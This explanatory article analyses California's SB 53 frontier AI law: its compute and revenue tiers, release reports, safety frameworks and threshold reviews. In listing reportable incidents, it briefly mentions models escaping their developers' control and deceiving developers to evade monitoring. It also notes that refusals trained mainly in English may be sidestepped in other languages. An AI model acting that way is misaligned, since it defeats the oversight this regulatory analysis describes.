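# Basic Release Reports for All Frontier AI Developers, Safety Frameworks for the Largest

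## Two kinds of disclosure and two groups of developers

Some laws on artificial intelligence apply only to the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. These laws rely mainly on disclosure, requiring the companies to publish facts about what they have built and, in some cases, about how they guard against its worst dangers. The leading example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gave its starting date as 1 January 2026 in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

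SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a short report when it releases the model. Only developers with high revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

### Frontier models and training compute

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer has trained on broad data for general use, so that the same model can draft a contract, write software or answer a question about chemistry. It gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful outputs. The term "frontier models" ordinarily means the most capable foundation models of the day. In an analysis of SB 53 dated 11 September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave as examples OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's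 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1.

"Most capable of the day" is no use as a legal test, since a developer could not tell in advance whether it would meet it. SB 53 counts arithmetic instead. Training compute is the total number of operations on numbers that computers perform in training a model, and one such operation is a FLOP. A frontier model, for the purposes of the Act, is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 of them. A machine that performed a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to get there. (The figure is an amount of work and not a speed, although the committee's analysis at one point glosses FLOP as operations "per second".)

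There are decent reasons to use training compute as the measure. The committee's staff attributed most AI progress to "scaling", meaning more resources for training, so frontier models have generally been the ones that took the most compute. Compute also tracks spending. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, described developers at this level as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). And a developer can plan its compute before training starts, whereas it can measure a model's abilities only once there is a model to test.

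Still, compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. The experts Newsom asked for advice thought a compute threshold might work best as "an initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny" (quoted in an earlier analysis, from July 2025, by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025)). When the bill became law, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that DeepSeek's latest models fell below. So DeepSeek's R1, one of the committee's four examples of a frontier model, probably did not qualify as one under the bill the committee was analysing.

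### Cards, release reports and safety frameworks

Developers published documents about their models before they were required to. A model card, or system card, is a developer's account of one model's uses, the tests the developer ran and the limits those tests exposed. Some cards contain alarming material. Google disclosed in the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed the company's early-warning level for help with serious cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in its card for o3 and o4-mini that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. Other cards give little detail. Cards have no common format, and the Assembly committee's staff worried that the differences between them could give the false impression that some models are safer than others.

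A release report is a document that a law requires a developer to publish when it releases a model. SB 53 calls it a "transparency report" and requires the developer to post it on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model used only inside the company therefore needs no release report, however capable it is. A developer can meet the requirement by including the required items in a model card. A basic release report contains only the seven items required of every frontier developer, such as the release date and the languages the model supports.

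Unlike a release report, a safety framework covers the company rather than one model. The Act, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary forerunner. In such a framework, the developer states which levels of ability would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, what protections it will apply when a model reaches one, and who inside the company checks that all this happens. California does not prescribe the levels or the tests, but it requires each large developer to follow the rules it writes for itself.

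Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes bias, bad medical advice and job losses, however much harm they do.

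The framework and the release report are most useful together. Suppose a company reports that its new model scored 40% on a test of virology knowledge. A reader needs the framework to know whether the company regards that score as harmless or as grounds for holding the model back. A reader with only the framework would know the company's rule but not whether anyone applied it to this model. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise, in their release reports, the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks. Smaller developers have no framework to report against, and their release reports can omit any discussion of risk.

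### Who owes what

The Act separates the two groups of developers by revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The Act has no separate name for smaller frontier developers, which have trained or begun to train a frontier model but had revenue at or below that amount.

| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
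|---|---|---|
| Publish a release report with the seven basic items | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the part played by outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | No | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | No | Yes |
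| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Yes | Yes |
| Make no such statement about following the framework | No | Yes |
| Do not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers or violations, and tell them their rights | Yes | Yes |
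| Run an anonymous internal channel for such reports | No | Yes |
| Face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation of the disclosure and reporting duties | No | Yes |

All frontier developers have duties beyond publishing a basic report. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a company with ten employees must do so on the same terms as Google. These incidents include theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. They also include cases, outside tests designed to provoke such behavior, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring and so materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt. The rule on false statements does not require smaller developers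 to discuss catastrophic risk, but those that do must not mislead. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that releases a frontier model and publishes nothing has broken the law, but SB 53 itself does not let the Attorney General seek a fine. The Act's employee protections have separate remedies that do apply to smaller developers.

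Secondary accounts of SB 53 often get these rows wrong. *California's SB 53*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments among the things that all frontier developers must publish, when only the large ones must. Singer and Phillips-Robins make the opposite mistake by limiting incident reporting to large developers. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the signing announcement from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, covers the safety framework in its entry on transparency but omits the release report.

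### How the split arose

The two-tier scheme emerged late in a two-year debate. In 2024 Wiener introduced SB 1047, a much more demanding bill with no lighter tier. It applied to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training a model, they would have had to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the model down, and later they would have had to submit to outside audits. The bill would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set up a state board to oversee the system.

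Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that such a law could give the public false comfort, since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* acknowledges that the group endorsed no particular bill. The group argued for a policy of "trust, but verify", in which developers would be more open about risks and safety practices, backed by incident reports, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

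SB 53 already existed by then, as a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate had passed it 37 to 0 in May. In July Wiener rebuilt it around the working group's ideas, at first with a single class of "large developers" defined by compute alone. The Assembly committee then added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to keep the burden off startups. Anthropic had used the same figure days earlier in its own transparency proposal. A company with less revenue would have owed no release report and no framework, even if it trained a frontier model.

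The present arrangement dates from the amendments of 5 September 2025, which raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million and, for the first time, required developers below the line to publish something. The short report replaced the full set of duties for a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue, and was a new duty for one with $50 million. This may be why supporters described the same text so differently. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the amendments "add new transparency requirements for small developers", according to the transcript published as CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Anthropic's letter of support praised the bill for "providing exemptions for smaller companies".

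The September amendments also cut back other parts of the bill. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered, leaving the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the Legislature each year.

Assembly committee staff gave the official reason for the tiers in one sentence of their September analysis. They wrote that the structure lets the bill "place more stringent transparency obligations" on "the better-resourced large frontier developers", while every frontier developer remains subject to "baseline transparency and reporting requirements as well as whistleblower protections". Wiener said at the hearing that "we don't want to place the same obligations on startups" as on Google, Meta or OpenAI.

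Both statements are about what a company can afford, not how dangerous its model might be. Two models trained with the same compute may be equally dangerous whatever their makers earn. The Legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty, because the Act includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. So the first question about the scheme is why revenue should decide who must publish a safety framework.

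The second is what the basic release report should say. Wiener told the committee that companies below the line would "disclose basic high level safety details", and the Senate's floor analysis likewise says that developers explain in the shorter report whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. But none of the seven items in the enacted list is a test result, a risk assessment or a description of a safeguard, though a developer's restrictions on use may touch on safety. A smaller developer can comply in full without disclosing whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities.

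## How a developer is placed in a tier

A company determines its tier under SB 53 in two steps. It first adds up the compute used to build each of its models. If any model has passed 10^26 operations, or will under current plans, the company then checks its revenue for the previous calendar year. This is easy for Google, but it can be hard for a company that builds on someone else's model or has grown very fast.

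### Adding up the compute

Only foundation models count. A system built solely to predict the shapes of proteins falls outside, however much compute went into it.

For a qualifying model, the total includes the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts) and other material modifications. The total carries over between versions, so a developer that starts with a model at 7 × 10^25 operations and uses another 10^25 on each of four updates crosses the threshold with the fourth. Integer and floating-point operations both count, so switching number formats does not change the total.

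AGORA's copy of the Act does not mention compute used for discarded experiments or for generating artificial training data with another model. The Act lists what the total "shall include" but does not state that the list is complete, so a cautious developer near the threshold would probably count both. A developer can leave out compute used to answer users' questions after release, because that is not training on any ordinary reading.

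A person who has "initiated the training" of a model and "intends to use" enough compute is a frontier developer even before the training is finished. Several of the Act's duties depend on this early start. A large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model internally, and an employee may need protection for reporting a danger months before launch. If developers qualified only once their total compute passed 10^26, those duties would begin after much of the danger they address. The drawback is that outsiders cannot see how much compute a company intends to use.

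### Estimating a total in advance

Developers can estimate the compute for the main training run with a simple formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and N is the number of active parameters, which are the weights the model uses on any one token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen as the token passes through the model, and about four more are needed to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. N includes only active parameters because many recent models are divided into specialised parts and use a few of them at a time. Such a model may have a trillion parameters and use a twentieth of them on each token.

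Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% below the 10^26 threshold. The laboratory has no duties under the Act if it stops there. But reinforcement learning that adds another 10% would bring the total to about 1.06 × 10^26 and make the model a frontier model.

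When this laboratory became a frontier developer depends on its plans. If it planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it qualified when training began. If it thought of it only after releasing the first version, that release needed no report, but the improved version does.

A model with 49 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens has a C of about 8.8 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold. Its developer is in neither tier, even if the model beats every rival at hacking or virology, because SB 53 has no test of ability. The model would reach the threshold only if further training used about ten times as much compute as the original run.

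An outsider who does not know N or D can sometimes estimate compute from the hardware instead. If a company runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches the 10^26 threshold in 29 days. A company with 1,000 such chips would need about eight years.

### Models that began as someone else's

Many companies fine-tune an existing foundation model instead of training one from scratch. The Act leaves open whether the compute someone else used to train the original counts towards the fine-tuning company's total.

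The definition of a frontier model counts the computation used in "the original training run" and does not require the same company to have carried out that run. A software company with $20 million in revenue might download a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tune it with another 10^22, about one thirty-thousandth as much. On this reading, the company has trained a frontier model and must publish a basic release report when it deploys the result. A bank with $5 billion in revenue that did the same would be a large frontier developer and would need a safety framework for catastrophic risk.

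The definition of a frontier developer, however, suggests that the software company is not one. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" the necessary compute, and the company has used only 10^22 operations, which is far too few.

This narrower reading seems better. It gives effect to the words "the person has used" and fits the Legislature's stated wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The section on revising the definitions also describes the intended targets as developers "who are themselves at the frontier". But suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another buys it and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that many operations itself, so the frontier model would have no frontier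 developer and nobody would owe a report on it.

The law firm Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* advises companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate the cumulative compute. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not settle whose compute counts toward the total. A company that only resells access to another developer's model is outside the Act on either reading, because it has trained nothing.

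### Checking last year's revenue

The $500 million threshold applies to the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Gross revenue is money from sales before costs, so a company can lose billions and still count as large. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing is a smaller frontier developer, even if it spends all of it on training.

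An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The revenue need not come from AI or from California. A ten-person research company owned by a supermarket chain would therefore count as large because of the chain's grocery revenue. An investor with a minority stake is an affiliate only if the stake gives it control, a term the Act's definitions do not explain. The missing definition could matter for a young laboratory whose main backer is a cloud-computing company with special rights over the laboratory's decisions.

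Because the test uses the preceding calendar year, a developer's tier can change only on 1 January. Suppose a laboratory earned $30 million in 2025, released a frontier model in February 2026 and had earned $4 billion by December. It remains a smaller frontier developer throughout 2026 and becomes a large one on 1 January 2027. If it releases its next model on 30 December 2026, it needs only a basic release report. For a release on 2 January 2027, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and the company must have a published safety framework.

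The framework provisions include no grace period, so the laboratory would need to write its framework during the autumn, while it was still legally classified as small. It might also have to act before its accountants had closed the books. Conversely, a company whose sales collapse keeps the heavier duties until the following January.

Last year's revenue is a figure that a company already has, but it works better as a dividing line in a slow-growing industry than in one where a laboratory can go from almost no sales to billions in a year. Such a laboratory could have millions of users for up to twelve months with no duty to explain how it manages catastrophic risk.

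### Who is in each tier now

California keeps no public list of frontier developers under the Act, and release reports don't have to include how much compute went into the model, so outsiders have to estimate it. The most thorough public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. When a developer has disclosed a model's parameter count and amount of training data, or the number of chips and length of training, Epoch calculates compute from those figures. Otherwise it often infers compute from test scores, because models with more training generally score higher.

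When Epoch tested this inference on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. A model estimated at 7 × 10^25 could therefore easily be on the other side of the threshold. Epoch did not test the inference on reasoning models, because their scores depend partly on the extra compute they spend working through a problem before they answer.

Its list of the largest models runs to the middle of 2025:

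| Developer | Estimate by Epoch AI, in operations | Position against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3: 4.6 × 10^26 | Over |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Perhaps over |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5: 6.4 × 10^25; no figure for o3 | Unclear |
| Google | No figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unclear |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2 × 10^25, while still in training | Under |
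| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus: 3.6 × 10^25 | Under |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25 | Under |
| Inflection | Inflection-2: 1.0 × 10^25 | Under |

Only Grok-3 is clearly over the threshold. Epoch labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and the range extends down to half the threshold. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is below the threshold, although Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that outside analysts had put recent OpenAI models above it. Outsiders often cannot estimate a model's total compute to within a factor of two, though the company that trained it knows the figure.

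The list is also old, and the big developers have kept building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names the largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (the present name of xAI). All five very probably belong to the upper tier today. They almost certainly meet the revenue test, since Google and Meta each take in more than $100 billion a year, OpenAI and Anthropic had sales in the billions in 2025, and SpaceXAI can count SpaceX's rocket and satellite income. The evidence on compute is weaker because it rests on the scale of their operations, not on published totals for their current models. But less than twice GPT-4.5's estimated compute would cross the threshold, and OpenAI has had well over a year to use that much.

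Outsiders cannot confidently identify any developer in the lower tier. By Epoch's figures, every developer at or above the compute threshold has revenue far beyond $500 million. Independent companies with less money, such as Mistral and Inflection, were well below the threshold, and DeepSeek's models were also below it by the estimates that Singer and Phillips-Robins cited. This is unsurprising, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model usually has large sales already or belongs to a company that does.

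Still, the lower tier may not be empty. Zhipu and Mistral have had time to train much larger models since Epoch's list ended. A lab funded by investors rather than revenue could be halfway through its first frontier training run, which would make it a frontier developer before it had released anything for Epoch to assess. And if the compute used to train an original model counts toward companies that fine-tune it, the lower tier could already include many firms that have never thought of themselves as frontier developers. That question of interpretation may affect the number of companies covered today more than the revenue threshold does.

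The Act may cover developers based abroad. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, it is not expressly limited to developers based in California, and the state will probably try to apply it to companies that sell AI products there. A Chinese or French laboratory that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and offered it to Californians should expect to have to publish at least the basic report.

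### How many models will cross

These numbers should rise, whatever they are now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, among the best at something or historically important.

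They first projected the size of the largest training run in each future year, from trends in spending, in the computing power a dollar buys and in how long developers train. They then spread other models below that peak in the pattern seen since 2010, and counted how many landed above the threshold. The results depend heavily on investment:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
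|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The forecast dates from May 2025, but people still rely on it. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* used the forecast's figures to argue that a threshold meant for a handful of systems would soon cover a couple of hundred.

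These figures count models, not companies or release reports. Epoch treats a model and the variants that developers later make from it as one, whereas SB 53 requires a new report for each substantially modified version, which pushes the number of reports above the forecast. One company may also train dozens of the models, so 235 models might come from 20 developers or from 100. Epoch did not try to predict the number of developers, which is what matters for the lower tier. That number will probably grow, because as chips improve, 10^26 operations cost less and more companies with modest revenue can afford them.

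### A fixed line in a moving field

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model on the market had reached it then, but leading models have since passed it. In a page updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If growth continued at that rate for three years from Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest run would take about 6 × 10^28. A model just over the legal threshold would then be a frontier model only in the legal sense, since it would have used about one six-hundredth as much compute as the largest.

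That projection may be too steep. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Either developers have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to measure their bigger runs, or they have found better uses for the compute.

There is some evidence for the latter. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The big companies had been using much of their compute for experiments to find more efficient training methods.

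Efficiency creates the opposite problem from growth, because models with dangerous abilities can fall below the compute threshold. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today could be matched with 5 × 10^25 in two years, and the developer of the new model would have no obligations under the threshold. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on the working group's draft, the legal research institute LawAI warned that compute thresholds were at particular risk of becoming obsolete for this reason.

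LawAI also pointed to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute, and SB 53 does not expressly add the compute used to train the large model to the small one's total. New York's law covered distilled models until amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

Training compute is also a less reliable measure for reasoning models. The Center for Data Innovation notes that these models use much of their compute to answer each question, which a training total leaves out. Two models with the same training compute may differ widely in capability if one can spend an hour on a question and the other only a second.

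So the line is likely to cover too many models and still miss some dangerous ones. Covering too many is less serious for small companies under the current Act, because a company with $50 million in revenue and a mediocre model just over the line would have only the lighter set of duties. The burden would be heavier for rich companies with unremarkable models, which would need a full safety framework. If a model falls below the line, its developer doesn't have to report anything, however dangerous the model is.

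### The yearly review

The Legislature expected the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" to become outdated, so it ordered the California Department of Technology to review them and report by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The reviews are meant to ensure that the first two definitions keep covering models and developers at the actual frontier, and that the third keeps covering "well-resourced" developers. The Department can only recommend changes, so changing a threshold would require a new law.

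The Act tells the Department what to weigh. It must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider similar thresholds elsewhere. If federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the Department must align with it as far as the Act's purposes allow. Three further criteria describe a good test:

- A developer should be able to tell early, preferably before training or deployment, whether the test covers it.
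- The determination should be simple.
- People outside the company should be able to verify it.

Under the present compute test, a developer can calculate in advance where it falls, because it chooses N and D before training and can work out C from them. The test is also fairly simple, except for fine-tuning and the kinds of compute that may not count. It is hard to verify, as Epoch's factor of 2.2 shows. Requiring developers to publish training compute in the release report would fix much of this problem, at least for models whose developers admit to being over the threshold.

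A company can easily apply the revenue test, but a training run can last past New Year, so a growing laboratory may start training a model without knowing which tier it will be in when it releases the model. Anyone can check a listed company's revenue in its accounts, but for a private company, outsiders often have only press reports and the company's own announcements.

The obvious replacements have trouble with the same criteria. Epoch AI's database classes a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute at release. A rule like that would adjust automatically as the field advances, but a developer could not know before release whether its model would be in the top ten, because that would depend on what its rivals released in the meantime.

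The Center for Data Innovation wants the federal government to develop a definition based on dangerous abilities. This would directly address small, capable models, but a developer would have to train and test a model before learning whether the law applied. A lower compute threshold would cover more of the efficient models, but also many harmless ones. There is a decent case for accepting the extra harmless models in the lower tier, where the duties are light.

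The Department has begun work and invited the public to comment on each definition through a form on its page about the review, California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It promised to consider comments received before 1 June 2026 and reserved the right to publish them with the senders' names. It does not appear to have published a draft. In early August 2026, the state register entry, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the January deadline but no filing date.

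Governor Newsom convened a separate panel after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. In November 2026, it recommended measures including independent testing of models and a state power to order dangerous systems shut down. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mentions no change to the compute or revenue thresholds. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, a few weeks before the Department's advice on those thresholds is due.

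## What every frontier developer publishes at release

A smaller frontier developer does not have to publish anything about a model until it deploys the model, even if training takes a year.

### When the report is due

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a developer to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously" on its own website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or an old one it has substantially modified. The developer does not have to send the report to any state office.

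Under the Act, a limited preview counts as deployment unless its "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. If a company gives a new model to 20 security researchers so that they can look for flaws before launch, that is evaluation, and no report is due. If the company instead sells early access to 20 banks that want help with loan applications, it has deployed the model, even if the contract uses the word "preview". A single bank would be enough, because the definition requires only "a third party".

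SB 53 can require a report for a private sale, because the Act does not require a frontier model to be publicly available. Clifford Chance's *SB 53* (2025) incorrectly describes the Act as covering developers that make a frontier model "publicly available to Californians". In the digest at the head of the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, that phrase describes a separate state law on documenting training data.

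Free public trials are harder to classify because the company may want feedback while its users want help with everyday tasks such as homework. The Act has no rule for mixed purposes beyond the word "primary", and it does not limit the number of testers or the length of a test. A company could probably defend a month's trial with 300 volunteers who fill in questionnaires. It would have more trouble defending a trial open to everyone in which most use was unrelated to testing.

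An open-weight release, in which the developer posts the model's weights for anyone to download, counts as deployment. Deploying includes making a model available for "modification" and "copying", and a download allows both. The deadline matters more for an open-weight release than for a model the company runs on its own computers. If a reader of the report spots a problem, the company can switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

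A company that uses its model only internally stays exempt even if it sells software that the model wrote, because customers receive only the software. It loses the exemption if it offers the model through a chatbot, because customers are then using the model itself. The Act defines "affiliate" but not "third party", so it is unclear whether a laboratory that shares a model with its parent company has deployed it.

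The Legislature knew that release reports would miss internal models. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in their September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment", and gave this as the reason for requiring large developers to report to the state on internal use. Smaller developers have no such duty, so the public and the state may never learn that a smaller developer's internal model exists unless there is a critical safety incident or an employee comes forward.

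### What counts as a substantial modification

Developers change their models often, and most changes are small. A fix that stops a model from misformatting dates should not need a new report. A version retrained to operate a computer unsupervised for hours almost certainly should have one. A much less obvious case is a month of reinforcement learning that raises a model's score on a programming test from 60% to 75%.

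SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It seems more sensible to judge a modification by how much it changes the model's behavior than to count all fine-tuning as substantial. The closest guidance is the law's definition of a frontier model, which includes the compute used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". That wording could be read to mean that any fine-tuning counts, but a developer that fine-tuned its model every week would then owe 52 reports a year, and the Legislature could have used the word "material" again if it had wanted the same test.

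It is also unclear whether a company owes a new report when it changes the software around a model but not the weights. For example, it might remove a filter that blocked questions about pathogens, or connect the model to a web browser. Users could then do more damage with the model, but the company has arguably not modified it, and if so, no new report is required.

The Nelson Mullins guide *California SB 53* (Acheson and Epstein, 2025) advises companies to define "substantially modified" in their internal policies and suggests that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes could count. It also suggests keeping a public record of reports with revision dates. This is good advice, but only large developers must publicly explain, in their safety frameworks, how they determine when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A smaller developer can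 decide case by case without explaining its decisions. If it releases a new version without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke the law or judged the change too small to count.

A published framework does not always answer the question either. OpenAI (2026) released a framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no express test for substantial modification. It does list events that could lead the company to update a report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act:

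- further training that materially changes what the model can do
- new uses or integrations that materially increase risk
- a serious incident

OpenAI also commits to considering every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. SB 53 has no such exception, so a substantially modified version needs a report on the day it is deployed, even if its replacement is due in three weeks.

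The same loose phrase may appear in other laws. In a post about its compliance with SB 53, Anthropic summarised its proposal for a federal law under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified". The summary does not define the phrase.

### The seven items

The Act lists the contents of the basic report under seven letters, A to G. Lawyers' summaries sometimes give a different number. DLA Piper (2025) counts six because it treats languages and output modalities (the forms in which the model produces results, such as text, images or sound) as one item. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) makes a worse mistake by adding items. It includes risk assessment results and third-party involvement in the report that "all frontier developers, not just large ones" must publish,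 but the Act doesn't require smaller developers to publish either.

The Act does not say how much detail any item needs, so developers can comply with very different answers:

| Item | A minimal answer | An informative answer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | The company's home page | The home page and a page for this model, with its documentation and earlier reports | Anyone trying to find out who made a model |
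| Means of contact | A general enquiries form | A staffed address for safety reports, with a time limit for replies | A researcher who has found a flaw, or a victim of misuse |
| Release date | One date | The date of each stage of access, from the first outside customer onward | A journalist or official checking whether the report was on time |
| Languages supported | "English and Spanish" | A list showing how well the model works in each language and whether the developer tested its safeguards there | A buyer abroad, or a researcher looking for weak spots |
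| Output modalities | "Text" | Text, including commands that can operate other software | A company deciding what access to give the model |
| Intended uses | "General assistance" | Particular users and tasks, and tasks for which the model is unsuitable | A hospital or school deciding whether to buy |
| General restrictions on use | "No unlawful use" | Every general ban and license condition, and how the developer enforces them | A customer's lawyer, or someone who wants to report a violation |

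The contact item may be the most useful for safety. People outside a company often find faults that its staff missed, and they need somewhere to report them. The Act requires "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". The "natural person", meaning a human being as opposed to a company, is the sender. The developer has no duty to reply or even to have an employee read the message.

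The release date lets outsiders check whether the report was published on time. If the report gives 1 May as the release date and an archived copy of the website shows that the report appeared on 9 May, it was late. This check works less well for staged releases. A company might sell access to a few customers in March and open the model to everyone in May. The report was due in March, but if the company gives only the May date, readers have no reason to suspect that the report was late.

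The Act also leaves "supported" undefined. A model trained on large amounts of internet text can often write passable Portuguese even if its developer never tested it in Portuguese, so it is unclear whether the developer should list the language. A short list might mean that the model is poor at other languages, or only that the developer will not vouch for them. The difference matters for safety if the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests mainly in English, since users can still write to it in Portuguese.

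The modalities item covers only outputs, so developers need not report that a model can read photographs or listen to calls. It also reveals little about what a model can do. "Text" would be a complete answer both for a chatbot that answers questions and for an agent that breaks into a computer network by writing commands that other software carries out.

Descriptions of intended uses tend to be vague because SB 53 applies only to models "designed for generality of output". A reader already knows that any model with a release report has general uses, so the description is informative only if the developer volunteers something narrower, such as a warning against using the model to choose drug doses.

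The restrictions item covers only "generally applicable" restrictions, so special terms negotiated with one customer can stay private. A developer that imposes no general restrictions, as might happen with an open-weight model under a permissive license, could lawfully write "none". A ban on using the model to make weapons is a rule for users, so it isn't evidence that the model would refuse to help someone who ignored the ban.

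### A complete report for an invented model

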